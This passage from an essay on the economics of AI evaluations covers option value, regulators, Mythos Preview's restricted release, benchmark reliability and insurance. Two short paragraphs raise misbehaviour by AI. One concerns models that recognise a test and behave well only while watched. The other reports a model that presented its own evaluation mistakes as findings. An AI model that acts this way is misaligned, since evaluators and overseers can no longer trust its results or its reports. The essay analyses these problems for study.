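| 95% | 43.75 | 46 | 2.25 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

As the test improves, the premium in the last column falls from 45 to zero. But the total in the column beside it never falls, and with a perfect test it rises from 45 to 50. The ability to wait loses its value only because the test already gives the developer the information it would have waited for, without the delay.

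The table also shows that an imperfect test may matter little to a patient developer. After a "safe" result from a test that is 90 percent accurate, immediate release is worth 75 but waiting is worth 81, so the developer waits anyway. The test changes the developer's decision only if its accuracy exceeds about 94 percent. When waiting reduces the payoff more, less accurate tests become useful.

### When a rival learns too

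Even people who are free to ignore information can be made worse off by it when others respond to what they know. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two firms that sell the same product. To put figures on the example, suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the firms' total output. If the firms choose their output at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm moves first and the other sees its choice, the leader produces 6, the follower's best reply is 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The follower has more information than before and earns 7 less. It would earn more if it could commit to ignoring the leader's output, but the leader knows that it will respond to what it sees.

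A public test can hurt a developer in a similar way. Suppose a perfect test is run today, and a rival would respond to a safe result by building a competing product. The rival has to reserve its computing capacity this year, so a result next year would come too late for it to enter. If competition cuts the developer's gain from a safe model from 100 to 70, the early test is worth 35 to the developer, whereas waiting a year with neither firm knowing the result would have been worth 45. The developer would rather have waited whenever entry leaves it with less than 90. It can still wait after the early result, but waiting no longer keeps the rival out.

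If the test had been private, the developer might have avoided this loss. But the rival would infer from a prompt release that the developer considered the model safe, and would still enter if it learned this early enough.

The early test can hurt the developer without hurting society, because the 30 that the developer gives up may go to the rival, or to customers who now pay less. Society is worse off with the early test only if a safe model yields less than 90 in total to the developer, the rival and the customers, because it would have yielded 90 a year later. Suppose the rival spends 25 on a near copy of the product, takes 30 in sales from the developer, and leaves customers no better off. The rival makes a profit of 5, but the total falls to 75. Before the result is known, the expected total is 37.5 with the early test and 45 with waiting. If the copy had cost only 5, the total would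 have been 95, and the early test would have been better for society though still worse for the developer.

A developer's complaint that early publication destroyed its option value is therefore weak evidence of a social loss. It is stronger evidence if the rival's entry needlessly duplicates work, or if the rival rushes out an unsafe model.

### When a regulator cannot change course

Suppose now that 100 and −150 are the gains and losses to society, and that a regulator decides whether the model can be released. If nobody publishes an early test, the regulator waits a year and society can expect 45. If somebody does, pressure to act leads the regulator to make a permanent rule immediately, approving the model after good news and banning it after bad. Society can then expect 12.5 with a 70 percent accurate test and 37.5 with a 90 percent accurate one, the same figures as in the table for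 a developer that must decide now. An early rule is better than waiting only if the test is more than 96 percent accurate.

The loss is smaller if only bad news leads to a permanent rule. After a 70 percent test reports "dangerous", there is still a 30 percent chance that the model is safe, so waiting would have been worth 27. A permanent ban loses that value. Since the test reports "dangerous" in half of all cases, the expected value falls from 45 to 31.5.

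Rough tests do the most harm in these cases, whereas they did very little in the insurance example. But better tests don't always help when a regulator is in a hurry, because greater accuracy may persuade the regulator to act. Suppose the regulator ignores any test that is less than 80 percent accurate and makes a permanent rule based on anything better. If accuracy rises from 75 to 85 percent, the expected value falls from 45 to 31.25. The more accurate test makes society worse off because it leads the regulator to make a permanent decision that 85 percent accuracy doesn't justify.

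Iqbal and Rainforth study how to run an experiment when somebody else, or a rule, will decide what to do with the results. Their examples include a regulator that applies a set test to a drug trial and an inspector whose response to a safety inspection is fixed by law. For rules that depend only on how probable each state is after the experiment, they find that better information can never hurt if and only if the expected loss under the rule is a concave function of those probabilities. This means that its graph never dips below the straight line joining any two of its points.

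In the example, approval is worthwhile only if the model has more than a 60 percent chance of being safe, so a law that sets the approval threshold there satisfies the condition. But suppose the law instead requires approval whenever the model is more likely safe than not. With even odds and no test, the regulator holds the model back and society gets 0. A 55 percent accurate test reports "safe" half the time, and the regulator must then approve a model whose expected value is −12.5. With the test, society's expected value is therefore −6.25, which is worse than with no test or with a 60 percent threshold.

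Iqbal and Rainforth's remedy is to design the experiment with the rule in mind, which can mean deliberately collecting less informative data. Their method often did much better than standard designs in problems including clinical trials and consumer persuasion. For AI evaluations, it seems better to change the rule where possible, because many people besides the regulator can use the more informative result.

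### Sandboxes, pilots and early release

Some recent economic models let the regulator decide about release after seeing the results of a trial. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer can try an AI system on a limited number of users, and a trial with more users is more likely to reveal something. Some uncertainty remains even after an informative trial. Without regulation, developers make poor choices about trials and releases because they do not bear all the harm to others and, by assumption, are more optimistic than the rest of society. A tax on expected or actual harm does not solve the problem, because the right tax would depend on the developer's private beliefs. A regulator that can order a trial and then decide about wider release does not need to know those beliefs.

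Economists call such a controlled trial a regulatory sandbox. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted the approach since Britain introduced it in 2015, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that learning from a technology's use can justify spreading it faster when people can reverse their adoption. The case for holding back is strongest where release does irreversible damage.

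Business customers face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), whose author works at an investment firm, presents a theoretical model of a company that can deploy AI now, run a small pilot or wait. Deploying now sinks money into a system that captures only part of later progress, while waiting lets the company see how good the technology becomes before it commits. A pilot costs money and earns nothing at first, but it teaches the company how to use AI.

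Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm's yearly surplus is 10 times the quality of the AI it uses. Quality is 1 today and is equally likely to be 1 or 3 next year. Full deployment costs 20, and a firm that deploys now gets only a fifth of any improvement next year. Deploying now is then worth 2 over the two years, while waiting is worth 5, because the firm will deploy next year only if quality reaches 3. A pilot that costs 2 and raises next year's multiple from 10 to 12 is worth 6, so the firm runs the pilot. If next year's quality were certain to be 2, the average of the two possibilities, waiting would be worth nothing and deploying now would still be worth 2. This illustrates Tewari's result that uncertainty makes waiting and piloting more attractive without changing the value of immediate deployment.

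Faster progress can also delay commitment. If next year's quality were 2 or 4 instead of 1 or 3, the value of deploying now would rise from 2 to 4, but the value of waiting would rise more, from 5 to 10.

Tewari does not consider evaluations, but suppose a perfect test of next year's AI model is published today. If the news is good, the firm runs the pilot and can expect 14. If it is bad, the firm saves the cost of the pilot and gets 0. Its average result rises from 6 to 7. The firm is better off even though the test removes the uncertainty that made the pilot attractive. But Tewari's model has no competitors who could use the same news against the firm.

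*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose whether to release their AI systems now or later. A firm that releases now learns from experience whether its system is safe and can withdraw it if not. A firm that waits can run tests in the meantime, but gives the other firm a chance to win more of the market. The two systems may share the same flaws.

If testing is perfect and an untested release loses money on average in the first period, the firms' joint profits are highest when both wait. Yet both may release early. Suppose an early release again has an expected value of −25 in the first period, and the two systems are either both safe or both dangerous. In the second period, safe systems earn 100 each if the firms released them at the same time. If only one firm released early, it earns 160 and the other earns 40. When both firms wait, each can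 expect 50. But either could raise its own expected profit to 55 by releasing early, which would leave the other with 20. The other firm would then do better to release early too, since that would raise its expected profit to 25. Both firms therefore release early despite the perfect test, and each can expect only 25.

The problem here is that the test takes time, so a firm must delay its release to get the result. If the result had been available before either firm chose, both would have released safe systems at once and kept dangerous ones off the market. An evaluator who wants to slow such a race may therefore do more good by delivering results sooner than by making them more accurate.

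Choi and colleagues find no simple relation between the quality of testing and the danger of a rush. When tests are poor and the systems share the same flaws, firms can wait too long, because release is the best way to find out whether a system is safe and each firm hopes the other will take the risk. Better tests reduce the need to learn from release, and can turn this waiting into a race. In some cases rushing and waiting are both stable outcomes, and a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to. The economists link this to the fear of missing out. They suggest aligning firms' liability with the harm to society and reducing the advantage of moving first. Where that is not enough, they see a case for direct regulation based on risk.

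### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. No regulator had required the restriction, which was much like what Guerreiro and colleagues had proposed. They cite the case as evidence that developers do sometimes limit a release to learn.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, which let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years even though that operating system is known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined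 several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. The developers had fixed all of these flaws before the announcement. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that would let it prove later what it had known without giving attackers the details now.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead it gave access to large companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that nobody had yet developed safeguards good enough for a general release.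 In the terms of the release example, Anthropic kept its option to wait, but the benefit to defenders depended on how much they could repair before similar models spread.

Some of them fixed many flaws. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that version 150 of the Firefox browser, released on 21 April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. But repairs fell far behind discoveries in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and often only volunteers maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to a company statement reproduced on Openwall (2026), a computer security site. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixes in Anthropic's records. The company had added nearly 12,000 of those findings, but only 15 of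 the fixes, in the previous two months.

These totals overstate the failure. Most of the 37,966 were unconfirmed, and Anthropic had listed only 7,349 of them publicly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 5,276 remained after VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, so about 4 percent of these had a recorded fix. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the public list covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects, so if Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own software, the fix never appears there. The bottleneck is still real, and Anthropic acknowledges it. In October the company said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but its staff had checked only about 6,000.

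More than 1,600 findings were duplicates, and VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding goes unrepaired, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. For flaws that others found first, the model provided foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense, and that foreknowledge lost value while the reports waited in a queue.

The people who received the information also had to spend time dealing with it. The maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. The sole maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing software, who writes as pancake, received 372 reports at once and found no false alarms among them. But the project's policy was to fix and publicly disclose any known flaw within 24 hours, which he called a challenge for a hobby project run by one person. The policy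 makes sense when flaws arrive one at a time, but following it with 372 at once could mean telling attackers about flaws that nobody had yet repaired. This is a small, real example of how good information can do harm under the kind of fixed rules that Iqbal and Rainforth describe.

It took longer to establish how dangerous the model was. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that it was clearly more capable than earlier models, especially in multi-stage simulated attacks. But the journalist Quinn noted that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders needed to judge its claims.

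Three days later, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguished between exploiting known flaws and finding new ones, which much of the debate had conflated. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and placed the model around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 262 percent above their 2025 level in May, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on finding them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview's clearer advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was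 better at identifying which flaws mattered.

Epoch AI also explained why some people had thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos Preview. Some comparisons used an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks that were too easy for both models to reveal the difference. Newer, harder tests showed that the version Anthropic gave its partners was well ahead at exploiting flaws. A lead of some months roughly matches Anthropic's forecast of how long rivals would need to catch up, and suggests that holding the model back gave defenders months rather than years to prepare.

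Governments began responding before this evidence was available. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported on 20 May that officials in several countries had met with banks to assess the danger, and that by early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release models after safety testing. Some security specialists thought the reaction overblown. Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, said it went beyond what anyone knew about how the model's abilities would work in practice. A permanent rule written in May would have rested on comparisons that looked quite different by June, whereas meeting with banks left governments' later options open.

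The US government later went further with an export control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's next models of this class. But by October Anthropic was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified, so the directive had not permanently ended access to this line of models.

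## What present tests reveal, and who has committed by then

The examples of companies A and B assumed that a test had a known accuracy and that its result came out before anyone had signed a contract. Real tests may not meet either condition. If a score leaves most of the uncertainty in place, people can still insure against most of the risk, and if it comes out after they have insured one another, their insurance remains in force.

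However, many commitments do not involve sharing risk. A company that has signed a ten-year lease on computers, or rebuilt its products around one model, bears the whole risk and has fewer ways to respond to bad news. Early results therefore do the most harm to people who can no longer change their plans but haven't yet bought protection.

### One right answer or sixteen

Most published scores give the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably models answer easy questions. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four closely related questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The team asked each of 18 models every question six times, then estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions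 in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 right answers in total.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their average chance of being right on all 16 tries was 85.8 percent. Small differences between models also grew, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on all 16. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had a 98.8 percent chance of getting at least one of 16 tries right and an 18.6 percent chance of getting them all right.

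Which of these figures matters depends on what the model is used for. A hospital that uses a model to read forms needs every answer to be right, whereas an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of system on 30 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. At least one of ten attempts will then succeed 97 percent of the time, but all ten will succeed only about six times in a million. A score of 30 percent would lead the system's owner to underestimate the danger, and would lead anyone hoping to use the model for routine work to overestimate its reliability.

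Repeating a test corrects only some of its errors. About half of the shortfall that Kelly and colleagues found came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it got right some of the time. In most of the four-question families where a leading model made any mistakes, it made them on only one question. An evaluator who tries a dangerous task in a single wording could therefore easily miss a success that a slightly different wording would have produced.

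The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use. It includes only questions that at least one of a small panel of models had got wrong, and the models took it without a search engine or other tools. The scores also don't show which model is best, since the margins of error of the top three overlap.

### Getting a model to do its best

To evaluators, elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. One simple method is to let the model reason longer before it answers. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to its highest setting, its chance of 16 right answers rose from 35.3 to 67.6 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra gained between 18 and 20 points, but Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting. An evaluator therefore can't correct a low-effort score by adding a standard amount.

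The software that connects a model to a test can matter even more. On a test of how well models handle unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7 percent with the standard software of the foundation that runs the test and 99.9 percent with an adapter for the provider's own system (EconoTimes, 2026). The lower score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but the higher one is more relevant to misuse because a determined attacker can write an adapter too.

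AI models that run experiments can also make elicitation mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes what happened when Epoch AI gave models some of its staff's regular work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models, but it allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

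Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. But even a perfect score shows only the model's minimum ability, and the model could be far more capable than that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published the day the model launched, reported a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and acknowledged that this was the most the test could measure.

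A different kind of error occurs if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, then behaves differently in real use. OpenAI based one new evaluation of Astra's judgement on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. A model whose training data included reports of that incident might recognise the set-up.

This matters most for reassuring results, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous and a test classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly. A model that passes then has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If 40 percent of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, that chance rises to 34 percent. A failed test loses much less of its value, because the chance that a failing model is dangerous falls only from 90 to 84 percent. Running the same test again would not help much, since a model that recognised it once would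 probably do so again.

### Choosing what to publish

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted the 99.9 percent score, not the 62.7 percent one. EconoTimes also points out that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work. Readers could take the omission as bad news, just as Hirshleifer's planner could if he heard nothing about the alloy, but a company may have harmless reasons for leaving out a result.

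Customers choosing between OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 got no direct comparison from either company. OpenAI compared Astra with its own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reporting scores of 72.6 percent and 65.7 percent respectively on a test of computer use. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic had also compared Fable 5.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company was avoiding the comparison, because neither's newest model existed when the other ran its tests.

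Independent testers compared GPT-6 Astra with Fable 5.1 and disagreed about which was stronger. Artificial Analysis put Fable 5.1 first on its two main indices. Epoch AI's index put Astra ahead by 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields but judged it bad at software engineering. If A and B wanted a contract that paid out when Astra was the stronger model, they would have to specify whose test to use.

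Ezell and Bucknall describe four ways companies can manage evidence about risk. Companies can affect which research is done, control who sees it, influence how much others trust it, and avoid acknowledging what it implies. The categories come from the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, so they are a guide to what might go wrong in AI but don't show how often it does.

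Even a company that publishes everything may train its models for the test. Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this in *Strategic Evaluation* as a game in which an evaluator announces how it will score models and a developer then trains a model to score well. Society cares about every task that people use models for, including some the evaluator has never thought of. They prove that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome for society if it omits any of these, because the developer gains nothing by improving on the omitted tasks. This is true even if no test questions leak into the training data.

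Their remedy is to draw tasks at random from a private set, so that the developer has to prepare for anything in it. But a score based on a few random tasks is noisy. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, averaging nine tasks drawn from a much larger set gives a standard deviation of about 10 points, and averaging 100 gives about 3. Drawing more tasks reduces the noise but teaches the developer more quickly what the evaluator tends to ask. A benchmark that stays the same can become less accurate because developers have learned to prepare for it. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to keep adding new kinds of task.

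### From ability to consequences

Companies, insurers and workers mostly want protection against a model's effects on profits, losses and jobs. Tests of what the model can do provide only indirect evidence of those effects.

A model's score could rise a long way without affecting anyone's job, and then a small further rise could affect many. In October 2026 the two leading models in Epoch AI's study, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that its human employees would have to meet. Hong and colleagues count this as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. They explain AI's slow economic impact by arguing that a task passes from people to a model only once the model can do nearly all of it. Epoch AI did hand over one task, drawing basic charts, when Fable 5.1 became able to produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts.

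*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although two of them ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Ranking first on the index was therefore not enough to show that a model could do the work of an office like Epoch AI's.

Tests that use real jobs come closer to measuring what workers want to know. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare a model's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best system when the index began. This is rapid progress, but the index can't show whether clients will hire fewer freelancers or order more work at lower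 prices.

Profits depend on competitors as well as on the model. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that it may have to lower its prices. Kan and colleagues call Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and say it is already not worth its cost for many tasks. A model's effect on security is just as hard to infer from a test score. Evaluators could measure how well Mythos Preview attacked practice networks before anyone knew whether it threatened well-defended ones.

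The example of A and B shows roughly how much this matters for insurance. Suppose a test is 95 percent accurate about whether the AI model is strong, but a strong model makes A the winner only 70 percent of the time, and a weak one makes B the winner 70 percent of the time. The test then predicts the winner correctly 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 68 percent, of the time. If somebody publishes the result before the companies have insured each other, each loses 1.6. If the model's strength alone decided the winner, each would lose 10.7. Even a perfect test of the model would predict the winner correctly only 70 percent of the time, and each company would lose 2.0 if the result were published before they had insured each other.

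The 70 percent figure is invented, and the link will be closer for some risks than for others. A company that sells a single tool may know that it will go out of business if the next general-purpose model can do the same job. But for most businesses, present tests only roughly indicate what they would want to insure against, so the tests destroy little insurance.

### A timeline for one model

A developer sees a model's scores before deciding whether to release it, and the public usually sees them later. OpenAI published Astra's headline scores on the day it began giving organisations access, and planned to make the model available to all paying ChatGPT users within days.

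More thorough tests often come even later. Hong and colleagues note that grading real work takes more effort than running a standard benchmark. Both of Epoch AI's reports and *Humanity's First Exam* covered models that were already on sale. Outsiders therefore often learn the most about a model's usefulness from tests that are run too late to count as pre-deployment evaluations.

The table sets out a typical order of events and what is already settled when the developer publishes its results.

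| Stage | When it happens | What is settled when results come out |
|---|---|---|
| Computing contracts | Years ahead | Most of the capacity, but not which models will use it |
| Training | Months before release | Most of the spending, though more training can still change the model |
| Internal use | Before release | Staff may already rely on the model |
| Testing | Days or weeks before release | The developer has seen results that outsiders have not |
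| Release | Often the day the scores appear | The decision to release, but not how long the model stays available |
| Adoption by customers | Days to years after release | Little, except for customers with long contracts |
| Insurance renewal | Usually once a year | The terms of cover until the next renewal |
| Rules | Over several years | Existing law, but not most decisions about this model |

Computing contracts are by far the largest commitments with public figures. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) describes Anthropic's 2 November update to its prospectus. The commitments total $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and the buildings and equipment that support it. About $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months of the end of September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. About half of the total falls due by the end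 of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that another amendment, eight days later, raised the total by $5.5 billion.

Some of this money is committed more firmly than the rest. Agreements worth $213.8 billion either give someone a right to terminate or depend on unmet conditions. The conditions that Radar Digital lists include suppliers finding finance, sites and regulatory approval, so they offer no protection against a disappointing model. By contrast, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it.

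The phrase "before deployment" is misleading because a company's staff can use a model, and its mistakes can do damage, before it is released to outsiders. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers internal deployment in its review of the models' system card, the document in which OpenAI describes its tests and safeguards. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident, for example, was an internal prototype. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use.

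### Who can still change course

Developers get test results after they make their main spending decisions but before they decide on release and prices. At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. It may lose customers to competitors if it arranges too little, and it may be unable to pay if it arranges too much. According to EconoTimes, he said the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile. This is a form of self-insurance in which Anthropic gives up some sales if demand turns out to be high.

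A test of one model also provides little information about contracts that run until 2045. Between Epoch AI's October and November reports, both OpenAI and Anthropic released a new version of their leading model. If a model disappoints, its developer can use the same computers for the next one. A single bad result would therefore threaten the contracts only if it suggested that the company was falling behind permanently.

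Shareholders already carry part of this risk. Investors who bought before a test share the gains or losses from its result with the founders and staff, and publishing the result can't undo that. Fortune (2026) put the value of Amazon's investment in Anthropic at about $74 billion on paper, based on an April filing. But Amazon also expects Anthropic to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade. The investment adds to the risk Amazon already has as a supplier, because it would lose on both if Anthropic did badly.

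Most deployers, the businesses that build on AI models or use them in their work, make their main commitments after the test results come out. Kahn reports that businesses that pay by usage provided about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. This increases Anthropic's risk, because it would still owe its suppliers if they left. But leaving is harder for a customer that has spent a year rebuilding its software around one model, even if its contract allows it.

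Anthropic has tried to persuade large customers to sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel, in return for lower prices. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, little more than 1 percent of the commitments it disclosed in November. These contracts resemble insurance because the minimum spend protects Anthropic if demand for its models is weak, and the agreed rates protect the customer if strong demand raises prices. A convincing test published before they sign could make such a contract harder to agree on, because the customer would want a much bigger discount after bad news, and Anthropic would have less reason to offer one after good news. This is an inference, since Kahn presents the contracts as a response to Anthropic's fixed computing costs and doesn't mention tests. But the contracts are one of the few cases in the timeline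 where public test results could arrive just before two parties with opposite risks make a deal.

Insurers commit for shorter periods. Because businesses usually renew their policies once a year, a policy may cover losses from models that didn't exist when the insurer set the price. A test result published during the year doesn't change that price or the customer's cover, but at the next renewal the insurer can charge more or exclude the risk. This could leave customers worse off if they would have wanted cover for longer than a year.

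A worker's main commitments are an education and a career. Most people who already have jobs made these commitments before the test results came out, while many students have yet to make them. Workers have a lot to lose, since few can spread their income over several occupations as an investor spreads money over several companies. But a translator can hardly insure against machine translation by signing a contract with somebody who expects to profit from it, so there is no such insurance for a test to destroy. Early warning could help a student choose a different course, though present scores are a poor guide to which jobs will disappear.

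When regulators receive test results, they have already written the existing rules but have yet to make most decisions about the model. They can also revise many of those decisions later, unlike a developer that has signed a contract running until 2045. But if a regulator learns the scores only when the public does, the model may already be in use. The regulator can then restrict the model or order its withdrawal, but it can no longer decide whether the model should be released.

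## Insurance against AI harms, and what genetic testing shows

Insurance against AI harms is new and patchy, so the best evidence on how test results affect insurance comes from medicine, where some people can learn decades in advance that they will fall ill.

### Public results and private ones

The village clinic's list caused the Hirshleifer effect because the villagers and the insurer could both read it. If only the customers know their results, the result is a different problem, adverse selection. People who know they are at high risk buy more cover, and an insurer that can't tell who they are has to raise its price for everyone.

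Suppose the clinic tests half of the 1,000 villagers and tells each of them the result in private. On average, five learn that they will fall ill. The other 495 learn that they won't, and stop buying insurance. The insurer is left with those five and the 500 untested villagers, five of whom will also fall ill. It has to charge each customer $1,980 to pay bills of $1 million. An untested villager still has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of illness, so this is nearly twice the fair price. If the untested villagers refuse to pay it, only the five who tested positive remain, and the price rises to $100,000.

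If the clinic had published the same results, the untested villagers would have kept paying $1,000, and all the harm would have fallen on the tested half. Secrecy preserves some insurance because the untested villagers help pay for the five who know they are ill, but only as long as the untested villagers are willing to overpay.

### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease slowly destroys a person's memory, reasoning and control of movement. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and most patients eventually need years of care. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. Since 1993, a test has been able to identify carriers with certainty, but there is no cure.

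In *Genetic Adverse Selection*, Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009) studied who buys long-term care insurance, which pays for help at home or in a nursing home. US insurers asked applicants whether a doctor had diagnosed them with Huntington's disease, but not about genetic tests or their parents' illnesses. A healthy carrier could therefore buy a policy at the ordinary price without lying. For each dollar in premiums, an average buyer could expect 82 cents back, a 40-year-old with an affected parent $2.40, and a known carrier almost $4.

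The researchers followed about 1,000 people in the United States and Canada who had an affected parent but no symptoms, and who had not been tested when they joined. Ten percent of the general population owned long-term care insurance, compared with 25 percent of the people at risk and close to 50 percent of those who then took the test and learned that they were carriers.

People with an affected parent might differ from the general population in other ways, such as having watched a relative go through years of care. Comparing people who took the test with one another avoids this problem, because chance decided which of them had inherited the mutation. Carriers were about 30 percentage points more likely to own insurance than those who tested negative, and most of that difference arose after the test. But only 91 people took the test during the study, and the researchers inferred the results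 for 67 of them from later symptoms and participants' beliefs about their own status, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

Half of the carriers turned down a policy that paid back four times its cost. Oster and colleagues suggest that some of them expected Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, to pay for their care, and that others wrongly believed no insurer would accept them.

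### Forbidding insurers to look

Some governments forbid insurers from using genetic test results. In the United States, a 2008 federal law bans this for health insurance but not for life, disability or long-term care insurance, and some states go further. Such a ban prevents the Hirshleifer effect, because people with high-risk gene variants can't be charged more, but it leaves insurers exposed to adverse selection.

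Oster and colleagues used their estimates to model this trade-off for a single insurer selling one policy. When high-risk customers make up less than about 2.5 percent of the population, the insurer sells to everyone, and customers as a group are better off if their results stay private. Above that share, the insurer abruptly raises its price and sells only to the high-risk group. Letting it see the results would then help ordinary customers, who could buy cover again. It wouldn't hurt high-risk customers, because they already pay the full cost of their risk. If people are willing to accept a worse deal than the researchers first assumed, the threshold rises to about 5 percent.

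In 2009 they put the high-risk share at around 0.1 percent, even if everyone eligible for the relevant tests took them. They concluded that privacy would benefit customers for the immediate future but might harm them later. This is a forecast from a model and doesn't measure how any actual ban affected prices or sales. It also leaves out a possible benefit of bans, that people may be more willing to take a useful test if insurers can't use the result. Fear of losing insurance was one reason families with the BRCA1 gene gave for refusing their test results.

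No law forbids insurers from using AI evaluations, but a developer that keeps its results private has a similar effect. How much this matters should depend on who buys the insurance. Most hospitals that use a model know no more about its weaknesses than their insurer does, so they resemble the untested villagers. The few companies that build frontier models all know far more about them than any insurer does. If insurers covered only developers, they would have almost no uninformed customers to keep the price down.

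There is little direct evidence of adverse selection in AI insurance so far. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, surveyed firms and found more interest in cover among those that use generative AI heavily or have already had a serious incident. The association describes this as a hint of adverse selection. But insurers can ask about heavy use and past incidents and set premiums accordingly, so the survey may only show that firms with more at stake want more insurance.

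### What cover exists in late 2026

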